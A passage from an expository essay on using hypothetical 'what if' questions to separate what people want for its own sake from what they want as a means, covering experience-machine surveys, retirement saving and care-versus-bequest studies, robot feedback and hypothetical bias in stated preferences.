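The prison result is weak evidence about attachment to the status quo, because people who value reality may still prefer a pleasant illusion to a cell. The Monaco result is stronger evidence. Students who cared about reality had a reason to leave the machine, and so did students who cared only about pleasure, if they expected a rich artist's life to be more pleasant, but half of all the students stayed. In another version, all De Brigard told students about their real life was that it was not at all like the one they had experienced so far, and 59% stayed.

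These groups were small, and De Brigard did not give any of them Nozick's original question, so comparing his figures with the 16% means comparing different groups of students. The philosopher Basil Smith also pointed out in 2011 that leaving the machine would mean leaving everyone you know, so the seemingly irrational preference for the status quo may partly be loyalty to particular people. Weijers accepts that this loyalty may have made the bias look larger than it was, but thinks some bias would remain.

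Weijers's own result also has several causes. Support for the machine rises by about 40 percentage points between Nozick's version and the version with Boris. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, attributes 16 points to removing irrelevant features of Nozick's story, 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and 12 to giving the stranger a past that is half real and half simulated. Only the last change directly addresses attachment to the status quo, although choosing for a stranger probably reduces its influence too. So attachment to the present life seems to influence these answers but not fully explain them.

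### Does anyone want reality for its own sake?

Rowland's result is compatible with Weijers's, although the two seem to conflict. Weijers asked whether reality is worth giving up a lot of pleasure for, and Rowland asked whether it is worth anything when the pleasure is equal. A person who puts a moderate value on reality would choose the machine for Weijers's Boris and reality for Rowland's, just as the agent that values a key at 3 fetches it only when the detour is short. Rowland finds the same pattern in De Brigard's figures, where far more students chose to leave the machine for Monaco than for prison.

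The finding that 90% of participants chose reality in Rowland's study calls for caution, because they could not answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist would say. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a serious flaw. Rowland replies that participants also had to explain their choice, and that only one of the 73 who chose reality wrote that it made no difference. Most said that reality matters in itself. This is a fair reply, but people forced to choose between two options may come up with a reason afterwards.

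The encyclopedia also describes a "freebie problem". Even someone almost certain that hedonism is true should choose reality when the happiness is equal, because they give up no happiness and reality might turn out to matter. If so, people who choose reality in answer to Rowland's question may be hedging rather than expressing a desire for it. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer raise another doubt about comparisons of equally happy lives. A real life does some good in the world and a simulated one doesn't, so people may be judging which life is morally better when the question is only which is better for the person living it.

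Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, replaced the machine with a pill, and the share of people who chose pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. A person who takes the pill still lives in the real world and perceives it as before, but their feelings no longer suit their circumstances. The pill therefore tests the desire for fitting feelings, so the increase isn't more evidence against a desire for reality.

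De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still argues that psychological biases may explain people's preference for real life, and points out that some people find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. From the surveys, it seems likely that most people want contact with reality partly for its own sake, and that about half would give it up for a much more enjoyable life. But nobody in these studies faced a real machine. Smith considered this a fatal weakness, while the encyclopedia describes it as a strength because people think more calmly about a choice they don't have to make. That calm may help us judge what is good for us, but it is less helpful for finding out what people want if they would choose differently in front of a real machine.

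### When the supposition changes the desire

In 1978 the philosopher Robert Shope described a mistake he called the *conditional fallacy*. People commit it when they explain a present fact by what would happen in some imagined case, but overlook that the imagined case would change that fact.

Suppose a man visits his sister every week, and a friend wonders whether he does it out of love or to keep her good opinion. The friend asks, "Would you still want to visit her if you didn't care what she thought of you?" The man tries to imagine not caring what she thinks, but ends up imagining someone who doesn't love her, so he answers "no". The friend concludes that he visits to keep her good opinion, but the man's love was also missing from the situation he imagined.

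De Brigard's reversed cases may have the same problem. In them, students suppose that they have spent their lives in the machine, and anyone who had done so would presumably love the people they had met there. A student who answers "I'd stay" may be right about what that person would want without now wanting the same thing.

It often helps to ask what the person wants now for the imagined case, rather than what they would want if they were in it. Imagine a pill that makes parents stop caring about their children. A mother who took it might not want anyone to look after hers. But if someone asks her today what should happen to her children after she takes the pill, she will want them to be safe and happy. That answer is better evidence that she wants their well-being for its own sake, because she gives it while she still has the desire. This method does not work for every question. Alice can't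 say whether she would enjoy vegetables in an imagined case without predicting how they would taste to her, and she might predict wrongly.

### Desires with conditions

A father wants to play chess with his daughter this evening because he enjoys playing with her for its own sake, but only if she feels like it. Someone asks him, "Would you still want to play if she didn't feel like it?" and he says no. By the removal test, her being in the mood would wrongly count as the purpose of the game, when it is only a condition for playing.

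In *Desires*, Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley (2008) argue that a desire can have a condition as well as an object. Suppose a father wants to play chess with his daughter if she is in the mood. If she is in the mood but nobody can find the chess set, his desire is frustrated. If she isn't in the mood, his desire is cancelled rather than satisfied or frustrated, and he has no reason to feel that he has missed anything.

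A questioner can tell a condition from a purpose by asking whether the person has any reason to bring it about. If Alice eats vegetables for her health, she has a reason to do other things that make her healthy, and she would gladly take a pill that had the same effect. The father has no such reason to talk his daughter into the mood for chess. If he does try, he probably wants more than he admitted. He also would not accept a substitute for the game, though someone who wanted it only as a means should.

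The reward function therefore has to give a game of chess a high score only when the daughter wants to play. If the observer rewards chess regardless of what she wants, a machine that acts for the father may set up the board every evening, even when she doesn't want to play.

### What the question leaves out

The condition "if vegetables did nothing for your health" doesn't specify whether ice cream would still be unhealthy. Two people with the same tastes and the same concern for their health could therefore answer differently. One might imagine that diet no longer affects health at all and choose ice cream, while the other might imagine that only vegetables have changed and still choose vegetables.

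Nozick's scenario has a gap of this kind. In the 2018 surveys, Weijers offered 140 American adults a permanent place in a machine, and 42% said that they should accept. Another 101 people read the same text with an added paragraph, in which all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own. Participants would have no more contact with them in reality, although the machine could simulate them. Of this second group, 68% said they should accept. Some of the people who refused the first offer were probably imagining a real life with their family still in it, so they wanted to be with their family at least as much as they wanted reality.

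The economist Charles Manski studied this problem in *Analysis of Choice Expectations in Incomplete Scenarios* (1999). People surveyed about an imagined choice have only some of the information they would have if they really faced it. If they have to name a single option, they must guess the rest, and the survey doesn't record their guesses. Manski proposed asking for the percent chance that they would choose each option. Someone who would enter the machine if their family had gone and stay out otherwise could then answer "40%" instead of "no". This shows that the person is uncertain, but not about what, so it helps to ask which missing fact would change the answer.

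Asking about the principle instead of a scenario doesn't help. Weijers reports that people without training in philosophy confidently answer general questions about well-being, such as whether an event can harm you if you never experience its effects, but often contradict themselves when asked about an insult behind their back.

Adding more detail alone can't solve the problem either, because people don't always accept what a scenario tells them. Nozick told his readers not to stay out of the machine for other people's sake, since others could plug in too. Some of Weijers's students still refused because of their responsibilities to others. By his count, about a third of the students who chose reality had rejected some part of the story. Philosophers did no better in a study that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Guido Löhr, who also wrote *The experience machine and the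 expertise defense* (2019). Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers had ignored part of the scenario or added something to it, compared with 39% of the other participants.

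## Where have such questions separated motives that behaviour could not?

Many retired Americans spend much less than economists' standard model of saving predicts. They may want to leave the money to their children. Or they may be keeping it in case they need years of expensive care, with their children inheriting only what is left. In *The Joy of Giving or Assisted Living?*, Ameriks, Caplin and colleagues (2007) tried to find out which by asking retirees about invented situations in which a dollar could not serve both purposes. A revised version appeared in the *Journal of Finance* in 2011.

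### One dollar, two purposes

Long-term care is regular help for people who can no longer look after themselves. In 2006, a year in a shared nursing-home room in the United States cost $66,800 on average. Medicaid, a public programme for people with little money, pays for a single person's care only after they have spent nearly all their savings. Someone who dreads living in a Medicaid-funded home therefore has a good reason to save. Ameriks and colleagues call this dread *Medicaid aversion*.

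If a person saves for care and dies without needing it, the money becomes a bequest. An observer who sees the bequest can't tell whether the person wanted to leave it, just as someone watching the locked building can't tell whether the agent wanted the key. An observer can also wrongly infer that a person saved for care. Someone who saves only for their children has too much money to qualify for Medicaid, so if they fall ill, they will spend it on private care, even if a Medicaid home would have suited them.

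Retirees with children run down their savings at about the same pace as retirees without children. Many economists took this as evidence that bequests matter little, but the two groups could be holding on to their savings for different reasons.

Ameriks and colleagues built a model of a single retiree who decides each year how much to spend, without knowing how long they will live or whether they will need care. The model gives every outcome a *utility*, a number for how good it is for the retiree. With the values the researchers chose, and money in thousands of dollars, the utilities of spending c in a year and of leaving a bequest b are

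u(c) = −1 / [2(c − 5)²]

v(b) = −ω / [2(1 + b/ω)²]

Both numbers are negative, and closer to zero is better. The 5 stands for $5,000 a year, the least a person can live on. The first unknown is ω, the strength of the wish to leave a bequest. If there were no risk and no interest, the best bequest would be ω × (c − 6). For example, a retiree might have $200,000 in savings, an income of $30,000 a year, exactly 18 years to live and $100,000 of care costs at the end. If ω is 10, they spend $25,000 a year and leave $190,000. If ω is 30, they spend about $17,000 a year and leave $332,000.

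The second unknown, m, is the yearly spending that would be as good as a year in a Medicaid home. If m is 6, the home is barely better than subsistence. If m is 30, it is comfortable, and people have little reason to save to avoid it.

A strong wish to leave money to heirs (high ω) and a strong aversion to Medicaid (low m) both make people spend less. The researchers considered a healthy 65-year-old woman with an income of $25,000 and savings of $80,000, roughly the median person in their survey. If she spends $12,000 a year, she may care a lot about her heirs and little about avoiding Medicaid, or the reverse. If she spends only $10,000, we can infer almost nothing about ω, because fear of Medicaid alone could explain her low spending.

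Differences in wealth help a little, since they put people in different environments. A woman with $475,000 is in little danger of needing Medicaid, so if she spends very little she must want to leave a bequest. A very poor woman can't afford private care however much she saves, so if she saves heavily, that also suggests she wants to leave a bequest. But neither woman's behaviour shows what someone with wealth between theirs wants.

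### Locked boxes and a last year of life

In September 2006 the researchers surveyed older Americans over the internet and kept 938 responses. The median respondent was 64, and nobody who already needed long-term care could take part. The researchers called their questions *strategic survey questions* because they chose each situation to add to the evidence from spending.

In the first situation, the respondent wins a prize and must immediately divide it between two locked boxes. The respondent cannot use the money in the bequest box, which goes to their heirs when they die. Money in the care box can pay only for private long-term care, at $50,000 a year, and nobody can inherit it. The respondent must also keep the prize secret. The locks play the same role as the open door in the key example, because they stop money set aside for one purpose from serving the other.

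32% of people split the prize evenly when it was $100,000, but only 17% did when it was $250,000, and the answers to the larger prize were more spread out. Across both prizes, 126 people put everything in the bequest box and 120 put everything in the care box.

Even with the boxes locked, people can rearrange the savings they already have. A rich person who fears Medicaid may put the whole prize in the bequest box because their own money will pay for care. The same answer can therefore reflect different motives in different people, so the researchers needed the model to interpret it.

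Their other situation avoids this problem by giving everyone the same circumstances. Each respondent imagines being 85, living alone, with no care insurance and exactly one year to live, which they must spend in a care facility. They have $200,000 and an income of $25,000. With Medicaid, they leave all $200,000 as a bequest but give up their income and their choice of facility. With private care, they pay $50,000, leave $150,000 and can spend their income as they like. Any income they don't spend is lost rather than added to the bequest.

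Eighty-three percent of respondents chose private care. The median respondent was willing to take at most $50,000 out of the bequest to avoid Medicaid. The researchers had told respondents that Medicaid care is worse on average, which might have encouraged such answers. They argue that it didn't, because respondents had divided the prize before reading this, and those earlier answers implied an even stronger aversion.

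### Two clues that cross

An answer to the second situation isn't enough to separate the motives either. Suppose x is the most that someone would give up. At that price the two options are equally good, so, ignoring a small discount for the delay before the heirs receive the money,

u(m) + v(200) = u(25) + v(200 − x)

The left side represents Medicaid with the full bequest, and the right side represents private care with the reduced bequest. If x is 50, m is about 12 when ω is 10 and about 7 when ω is 30. A person who would pay $50,000 may therefore have a mild dislike of Medicaid and a moderate wish to leave a bequest, or a strong dislike and a strong wish.

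A stronger wish to leave money has to go with a weaker fear of Medicaid to explain the same spending, but with a stronger fear to explain the same answer. Spending and answers together can therefore separate the two motives, a bit as knowing that two numbers add up to 10 and differ by 4 tells you they are 7 and 3. For each person, the researchers found the pairs of ω and m that fitted their spending and chose the pair that best predicted their answers.

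Little or no wish to leave a bequest could explain the spending of more than 90% of the 268 single people studied. Adding their answers to the questions showed that fewer than half had a weak wish (ω below 10) and more than a quarter had a strong one (ω above 40). Medicaid aversion varied just as much. More than a quarter rated a year in a Medicaid home as equal to spending less than $1,000 above subsistence, while about 30% rated it as equal to spending $20,000 or more.

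In their answers, people without children also turned out to be more averse to Medicaid than parents were, possibly because they have no family to fall back on. So two people may save at the same pace, one mainly for their own care and the other more for their children, a difference that could not be seen in their spending.

The estimates are very precise. The method gave single values for 238 of the 268 people, and for the other 30 it narrowed the average range of ω from 74 to 4. But this precision depends on the model being right, and the model could not explain many people's spending. Of the 498 single respondents, 104 spent more than it predicts for someone with neither motive, 26 spent less than it predicts for someone with the strongest versions of both, and 51 spent less than its subsistence level. The researchers excluded all of these people and 49 others. They also assumed that everyone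 was equally cautious about risk, so they might have mistaken general caution for one of the two motives.

### Did people take the questions seriously?

In their *Internet Appendix for “The Joy of Giving or Assisted Living?”*, Ameriks, Caplin and colleagues (2010) compared the answers with facts about the respondents' lives. On average, people with children put 51.5% of the $100,000 prize in the care box, compared with 68.5% for people without children. People who had written a will or set up a trust also put less in the care box.

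The most convincing check involves insurance. People with long-term care insurance put less of the prize in the care box, which makes sense because they were already covered. But in the last-year situation, where they had to imagine having no insurance, they were more likely than others to pay to avoid Medicaid. They seem to have noticed that their coverage was gone in this situation.

The answers to the two situations were only weakly correlated, at 0.27 or 0.28 depending on the size of the prize. Some difference is reasonable, because a rich person can favour their heirs when dividing a prize and still choose private care when down to their last $200,000. But some people put the whole prize in the care box and then showed a strong wish to leave a bequest in the other situation. The researchers combined the answers, attributing the discrepancies partly to error and partly to real differences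 between the questions.

They also compared the model's predictions with national data on wealth and spending that they had not used to build it. The model closely matched the general patterns but predicted too much spending by healthy, wealthy old people. The overall match supports the model as a description of the population, although a different mixture of motives might produce similar totals.

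Vanguard, the investment company that paid for the survey, used it to help design a fund that made regular payments and let people withdraw their money. The fund took in almost $200 million in under three weeks. The researchers mention this as an example of the survey influencing a real decision, but it doesn't show which motive people had, since such a fund suits both.

### A second survey, with a different emphasis

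In *Long-Term-Care Utility and Late-in-Life Saving*, Ameriks, Briggs and colleagues (2020) asked more detailed questions of 1,241 single Vanguard customers aged 55 or over, whose median financial wealth was $527,600. They arranged the questions so that each added a few unknowns to those before it.

The first question was about risk alone. People chose between a certain $100,000 for the year and a gamble that might double or reduce it, which let the researchers estimate caution instead of assuming it. The second asked people to imagine being 80, with a 25% chance of needing care next year, and to divide $100,000 between a plan that paid out only if they needed care and one that paid out only if they didn't. Care was the only new element, so the answer showed how much they valued money when they needed care. The third introduced bequests by asking people to imagine being in their last year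 of life and to divide money between their own care and their heirs. The fourth added public care.

Incomplete scenarios usually make people fill in details for themselves, so the researchers tried to leave few gaps. In the second question, for example, insurance covers all hospital and doctors' bills, there is no public care, nobody can save or give away what is left, and a trusted outsider decides who needs care. People then took a short test on these rules, and if they got something wrong, they could reread the rules and try again. Nearly everyone got almost everything right.

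The researchers sometimes chose clarity over elegance. In the second question, each dollar in the care plan paid out $4, but each dollar in the other plan paid only $1. For both bets to be fair, every $3 in the other plan should have paid $4. Caplin, Luo and McGarry explain in *Measuring and Modeling Intergenerational Links in Relation to Long-Term Care* that the researchers thought this rate would confuse people.

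This time people put care well ahead of bequests. With $100,000 for their last year, many spent nearly all of it on themselves, and even with $200,000 many left nothing. The estimates imply that people see care as a necessity costing at least $37,000 a year, and a bequest as more of a luxury. The researchers then simulated what people would leave behind if they lacked one motive or the other.

| What the simulated people value | Average bequest |
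|---|---|
| Bequests, and extra spending when they need care | $505,000 |
| Only extra spending when they need care | $336,000 |
| Only bequests | $302,000 |
| Neither | $235,000 |

People with no wish to leave anything would still leave two-thirds as much on average, because they would die before spending it. Inferring motives from the size of bequests would therefore be badly misleading.

Ameriks and colleagues also estimated the model from wealth alone and from answers alone. Wealth alone gave very uncertain estimates, and the best-fitting preferences predicted answers noticeably different from those people gave. The answers alone gave sharper estimates but predicted too much wealth for people in the lower half of the distribution and too little for people near the top. So the stated preferences agreed only partly with what people had done. The mismatch could come from the answers or from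 the model used to predict saving from them. The researchers' preferred estimates use both kinds of evidence, with extra weight on wealth.

All three sets of estimates value care above bequests, but other economists have concluded the opposite from insurance purchases. Few people buy long-term care insurance, which suggests that they don't much want extra money when they are frail. Ameriks and colleagues reply that the insurance on sale is poor. In *Late-in-Life Risks and the Under-Insurance Puzzle*, Ameriks, Briggs and colleagues (2016) asked people how much of a better policy they would buy. People wanted more insurance than they held, though less than the model predicted from their other answers.

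Michaud and St-Amour (2026) add to the disagreement in *Longevity, Health and Housing Risks Management in Retirement*. They surveyed Canadian households about similar choices and concluded that bequests are among the main motives and that people put a much lower value on life with a disability. Canada's different public insurance may explain part of the contrast. Still, inventing a situation that separates two motives has not led economists to agree on how strong each one is.

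### What if care is for the children too?

The low estimates for bequests surprised people who believe that parents care deeply about their children. Caplin and colleagues suggest that the models are too narrow, because apart from bequests they include no other way for a parent to show concern. Parents also give money while they are alive, and some use gifts or inheritances to repay a child who looks after them.

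These questions can also fail to distinguish means from ends. When parents need care, much of the work falls on their children, who may suffer stress and tend to earn less. Suppose a mother puts her whole prize in the care box so that her daughter won't have to give up her job. The model will represent her as valuing her own care and having little interest in leaving her daughter anything, even though she chose the care to help her daughter. The locks separate two uses of money but don't show why the person wants either of them. Finding that out would require another question, such as "Would you still pay for private care if your daughter could look after you without hardship?"

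### Which feature of the scene matters?

Robotics researchers have used a simpler kind of counterfactual question. In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023) wanted to help people correct a robot that learned a task in one setting and failed in another. For example, a robot that learned to fetch ceramic mugs might crash when someone asks for a glass one. The owner may blame the coffee table, because the crash doesn't show that the glass was the problem.

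The system first asks the owner to demonstrate the right behaviour. It then searches for the smallest change to the scene that would have made the robot act as the owner did. Here, it would find that the robot succeeds if the mug is ceramic. It shows this to the owner and asks whether the material matters to the task. If the owner says no, the system makes copies of the demonstration with mugs of other materials and retrains the robot on them. This question is about a single feature of the scene, whereas DROPJ collected safety reasons for preferring one clip to another.

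The researchers first tried asking people which features mattered. In a pilot study, five people looked at tasks in which a robot arm puts one object on another, and none did better than chance. Two named too many features. When the task was to put a flower on a pan, they included the colours as well as the shapes, because they weren't sure what would affect the robot. The other three named too few. When the task was to put an object on a blue pan, they said the colour mattered but left out the shape. They could see a pan, so it didn't occur to them that the target might be a blue bowl in another scene.

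Five people are too few to show how common each mistake is, but the second mistake is worrying for any method that relies on imagination. The people who made it knew what the task was, and went wrong because they didn't think of the situations in which the missing feature would matter.

In the main study, 20 people each did 12 tasks. They first saw only the robot's failure and said what they thought had caused it, then saw the altered scene and answered again. Their second answers were significantly more accurate in all three test environments. The improvement was largest with the robot arm, where there were 29 shapes and 81 colours to consider. Part of the gain may have come from answering a second time, since the altered scene always came last. In simulations that corrected the right feature as often as people had identified it, retraining was also more efficient with the second set of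 answers.

The researchers also assigned some tasks in which the altered feature mattered, such as going to the blue object. In these, people correctly rejected the alteration 79% of the time, so they were considering the task and not just approving whatever the system showed them. But the researchers had written the tasks, so the answers measured how well people could apply someone else's goal.

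Even an answer about a person's own goal would not show whether they want something for itself or as a means to something else. One of the test environments had a key, a locked door and a goal beyond it, and some of the tasks specified a blue key. A person who says that the key's colour matters may like blue keys or may believe that only a blue one fits the lock. The system would have to change what the key does as well as how it looks to find out which.

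### Questions written by a language model

If people can't think of the situations that matter, a language model may be able to suggest them. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Li, Tamkin and colleagues had language models ask people open questions about what they wanted or invent borderline cases for them to judge. One topic was when, if ever, it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. The models then had to predict each person's judgments of new cases.

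People often gave more useful information when they answered the questions than when they wrote down their preferences or labelled ready-made examples. They also said the conversation took less effort and raised points they hadn't thought of. The three people in Peng's pilot needed this help.

The method tested prediction, and a good prediction doesn't require knowing why someone holds a view. Suppose the model's first question is about a starving father who steals from a supermarket, and its second is about a student who steals from a small bakery. If the person approves of the first theft and condemns the second, the reason could be the hunger or the size of the shop. Separating the two would require changing one while keeping the other fixed, as Peng's system does with colours and shapes. The new cases were also imaginary, so the test measured whether people's statements were consistent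 with each other, but not whether people would act on them.

### What the questions held fixed

| Question | What it changed | What it held fixed | What researchers compared the answers with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked boxes (2007) | What each dollar could pay for | The person's own health, family and savings | Current spending, children, wills and insurance |
| Last year of life (2007) | Age, health, wealth and time left | The same circumstances for everyone | The same facts |
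| Care or bequest (2020) | The same, with three different sums of money | The need for care and the time left | Current wealth |
| Altered scene (Peng) | As few visual features as possible | The task and the rest of the scene | The true cause of the robot's failure |
| Borderline cases (Li) | Whatever the language model chose | Nothing in particular | The same person's judgments of other cases |

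Respondents could answer the 2007 question about dividing the prize as themselves, but researchers needed to know about their savings to interpret the answers. The other 2007 question asked respondents, most of whom were in their fifties or sixties and in good health, to imagine being 85, frail and in their last year of life. This was harder to imagine, but researchers could interpret the answers without knowing anything else about the respondents.

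Neither survey followed people until their circumstances changed. Data on respondents' current spending and wealth can't substitute for this follow-up, because the researchers had already used those data to estimate the motives. A proper test would find respondents who later needed care and check whether those who had said they would pay the most to avoid Medicaid did so. The median respondent to the 2006 survey would now be about 84, and the person respondents had to imagine was 85.

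## How closely do hypothetical choices match real ones?

Following people until their circumstances change takes years. A much quicker test is to give one group a hypothetical choice and a similar group the same choice with real consequences. For example, one group says what it would pay for a steak, and the other has to buy the steak. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) describes the difference between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay as *hypothetical bias*.

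Such an experiment changes only whether the answer counts. It doesn't change the situation itself, as unlocking a door or making vegetables unhealthy would. But people who misreport what they would do in their current situation will probably do no better in an imagined one, so this is a minimum test for "what if" questions.

### By how much do people overstate?

Researchers usually measure the match by dividing the amount people say they would pay by the amount they actually pay. If people say they would give $20 to a wildlife fund and then give $10, the ratio is 2. Several meta-analyses have estimated the typical ratio by pooling the results of earlier studies. Murphy and colleagues pooled 28 studies. *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020) pooled 87. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) pooled 77 studies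 of things people buy for themselves.

| Meta-analysis | Comparisons | Average ratio | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | 83 | 2.60 | 1.35 |
| Atozou and colleagues | 462 | 2.11 | 1.41 |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 115 | 1.21 | – |

Published estimates of how much people overstate therefore include a fifth, a third and a factor of two and a half. Much of this disagreement comes from how the results are summarized. The ratios that Murphy and colleagues collected run from 0.76 to 25.08, and a few very large ones raise the average. If five studies found ratios of 1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 10, the average would be about 3 and the median 1.4, so the median is the better guide to what a typical study finds. Schmidt and Bijmolt used a measure that researchers usually average on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the effect of extreme values.

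The analyses also differ in which studies they include. Murphy and colleagues found 59 that reported both stated and actual values, and kept fewer than half. They dropped studies that used one format for the question and another for the payment, such as an open question and an auction, because the difference in format might itself change people's answers. Atozou and colleagues kept such studies. Schmidt and Bijmolt focus on consumer goods, so they leave out donations to public causes, where people have more reason to sound generous. Meta-analyses disagree about how much the type of good matters. Three earlier ones found less bias for private goods than for public ones and one found more, while the medians Atozou and colleagues report for the two are almost the same (1.41 and 1.39).

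Hypothetical bias also seems to grow with the sum at stake. The model that Murphy and colleagues fitted predicts almost no bias when people state a value of $10, but it predicts that a stated value of $32.50 is twice the real one. Some of this pattern may arise simply because overstating a value makes the stated value larger.

People sometimes understate how much they would pay. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) describes several studies in which drivers said they would pay less to save time than they paid on real toll roads. In a laboratory experiment on unexpected waiting, people valued their time 70% as highly when the wait was hypothetical as when it was real. People were also willing to pay more to avoid eating something unpleasant when the choice was real than when it was hypothetical. A common explanation is the *hot-cold empathy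 gap*, in which calm people underestimate how strongly they will feel when the moment comes. If this is right, no single correction factor can work, because people would overstate how much they want pleasant things and understate how much they want to avoid unpleasant ones.

### Can better questions remove the bias?

Survey designers have tried several ways to reduce this bias. One is *cheap talk*, a short script that warns people about the bias before they answer. Another is to ask people how certain they are and count only a confident "yes" as a yes. A third is to make the answer *consequential*, by telling people that it may influence a real decision or by making it binding. They can also ask people to choose between options instead of naming a price.

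Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, pooled 131 studies and found that all four remedies reduce the bias. The averages that Atozou and colleagues report are consistent with this. The mean ratio was 1.42 with a remedy and 2.52 without one, and the median was 1.08 with a remedy and 1.58 without. But researchers choose whether to use a remedy, and those who do may also run better surveys in other ways. Murphy and colleagues also found that such remedies helped, but the effect was no longer statistically significant when they replaced one control variable with a closely related one.

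A remedy can correct the average without correcting individual answers. If a warning makes everyone lower their figure by a third, exaggerated answers move closer to the truth, but answers that were already accurate become too low. Certainty ratings at least let researchers treat people's answers differently, although researchers still have to choose a cutoff for certainty.

The evidence conflicts on whether asking people to choose reduces bias. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose than when they named a price, perhaps because a choice reminds them of the alternatives. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that indirect methods, which work out a value from people's choices, overstate it more than asking for the value directly. The two analyses compared somewhat different things. Murphy and colleagues counted referendums and yes-or-no answers to a stated price as choices, along with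 surveys that compare several products. In such a survey, someone who picks one of three steaks may not ask themselves whether they would buy a steak at all.

The most obvious cause of the bias is that a wrong answer has no consequences. Making answers consequential addresses this, but people who think a company is using the survey to set a price then have a reason to claim they would pay less. Holding people to their answers avoids this problem and need not be expensive. *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (Fitzgerald, 2026) recommends telling people truthfully that only some of their choices, selected at random, will take effect.

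With this method, a researcher studying ends and means could ask people about twenty arrangements of the building with the key and the treasure, then draw one at random and build only that one. This would cost less than building all twenty, and people would still have a reason to take every question seriously. However, the researcher must be able to build whichever arrangement is drawn, so the method can't be used for impossible situations, such as a week in which vegetables do nothing for Alice's health.

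### Level, ranking and features

Hypothetical and real answers can agree in one respect and differ in another. They may agree on the *level* of a value, such as how many dollars something is worth to someone. They may agree on the *ranking* of options, so that people choose the same thing in both settings, or on which *features* matter, so that changing a fact moves both answers by the same amount.

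Suppose Alice would really pay $8 for a box of vegetables, $2 for the same box if it did nothing for her health, and $3 for ice cream. The health benefit then accounts for $6 of the $8. The table compares these payments with three sets of answers she might give to hypothetical questions.

| | Vegetables | Vegetables without the health benefit | Average of the two | Ice cream | Chooses vegetables without the benefit? |
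|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real payments | $8 | $2 | $5 | $3 | No |
| Answers all $3 too high | $11 | $5 | $8 | $6 | No |
| Answers all doubled | $16 | $4 | $10 | $6 | No |
| Answers with the right average | $6 | $4 | $5 | $3 | Yes |

If Alice adds $3 to everything, her answers are too high, but removing the health benefit still lowers them by $6. If she doubles everything, the drop is too large in dollars but still three-quarters of the total. Either way, an observer would reach the right conclusion about her reasons. The last set of answers is unbiased on average but the most misleading, because the drop is only $2. Alice therefore seems to want vegetables mostly for reasons other than her health, and she says she would still choose them over ice cream.

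Separating ends from means depends mainly on features, because it requires knowing how much less someone wants a thing once it no longer serves a purpose. Ranking matters when the observer asks for a choice, and the level matters when people weigh an imagined benefit against a burden they don't feel. If the agent that values a key at 3 overstates this by the median ratio of 1.41, it will report 4.2 and wrongly say that it would make the four-step detour.

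Most research on hypothetical bias compares only levels. Fitzgerald shows why this isn't enough, using the equation

amount = α + β₁D + β₂S + β₃(D × S)

In Alice's case, D is 1 if the vegetables have lost their health benefit and 0 otherwise, and S is 1 if the payment is hypothetical and 0 if it is real. β₁ is the effect of removing the benefit when the payment is real. β₂ is the bias when the benefit is still there. β₃ is how much the effect of removing the benefit changes when the payment is hypothetical. For the last row of the table, β₁ is −6, β₂ is −2 and β₃ is 4. If half the questions remove the benefit, the average bias is β₂ + ½β₃, which is 0. An experiment that compares averages would find no bias in these answers, although β₃ is large. To find β₃, researchers have to vary both the stakes and the fact in question.

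Few experiments test whether a feature of the situation affects hypothetical choices as much as real ones. Fitzgerald reanalysed three with public data, one of them set in a virtual shop. In another, people divided five euros between themselves and a stranger, and gave away about 9 percentage points more when the money was imaginary. The experimenters also varied whether the money started in the giver's envelope or the stranger's. Making the money imaginary changed the estimated effect of this by even more, in the opposite direction, but that estimate was very imprecise. In the remaining experiment, people estimated numbers after seeing an irrelevant one. Their estimates were about 6 points higher out of 100 when accuracy earned them nothing, but there was no detectable difference in how strongly the irrelevant number influenced them. Fitzgerald has proved that real and hypothetical choices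 can agree on average without agreeing on the effects of features. These data do not show how often one kind of agreement occurs without the other.

### Which features matter in surveys and in real life?

In *choice experiments*, people choose repeatedly between options whose features vary, such as steaks that differ in price and quality, and researchers infer from their choices how much each feature matters. Haghani and colleagues reviewed 57 papers that compared the results of such experiments with choices made in more realistic settings.

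In many studies comparing hypothetical and real purchases, people overstated their willingness to buy but weighed a product's features against each other realistically. In an experiment with beef steaks, people chose to buy more often when the choice was hypothetical than when it was real, but the extra amount they would pay for a better steak was about the same. An experiment with salmon had the same result. This is encouraging for "what if" questions, which also depend on comparing versions of a thing.

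People may choose more consistently in one setting than in the other, which makes every feature look more important in that setting. Researchers correct for this by comparing the features' weights relative to each other, as with Alice's doubled answers, where health kept its share of the total.

One exception is a study of food choices that Haghani and colleagues describe. Information about taste had more influence when people had to buy and eat the food, while information about health risks had more influence when the choice was hypothetical. If Alice is like these people, a survey will overstate how much she eats for her health and understate how much she eats for pleasure, even if it correctly predicts how many vegetables she buys.

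Results also vary between fields. Strong bias appeared in 11 of 18 papers on consumer goods and in nearly all of the 14 on transport, while 7 of 10 on health found little or none. The health studies have the advantage of using real decisions, such as whether people took up a vaccination or a treatment. But they all compared answers and behaviour from the same people, who may have tried to act consistently with their answers. The studies were also better at predicting who would accept something than who would refuse it.

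In other fields, the "real" choice was usually made in a laboratory. In the second part of the review, Haghani and colleagues count 39 studies whose benchmark was an experiment with some real consequences. Only 7 used people's everyday behaviour outside any study.

One of the best tests of whether features affect hypothetical and real choices similarly comes from Switzerland, where some municipalities used to hold referendums on individual foreigners' applications for citizenship. Voters received official descriptions of the applicants. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (2015), Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Teppei Yamamoto showed invented applicants to people from the same population and compared how much each characteristic affected support in the survey and in the real votes. When people saw two invented applicants side by side,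 the effects were within about 2 percentage points of the real ones on average.

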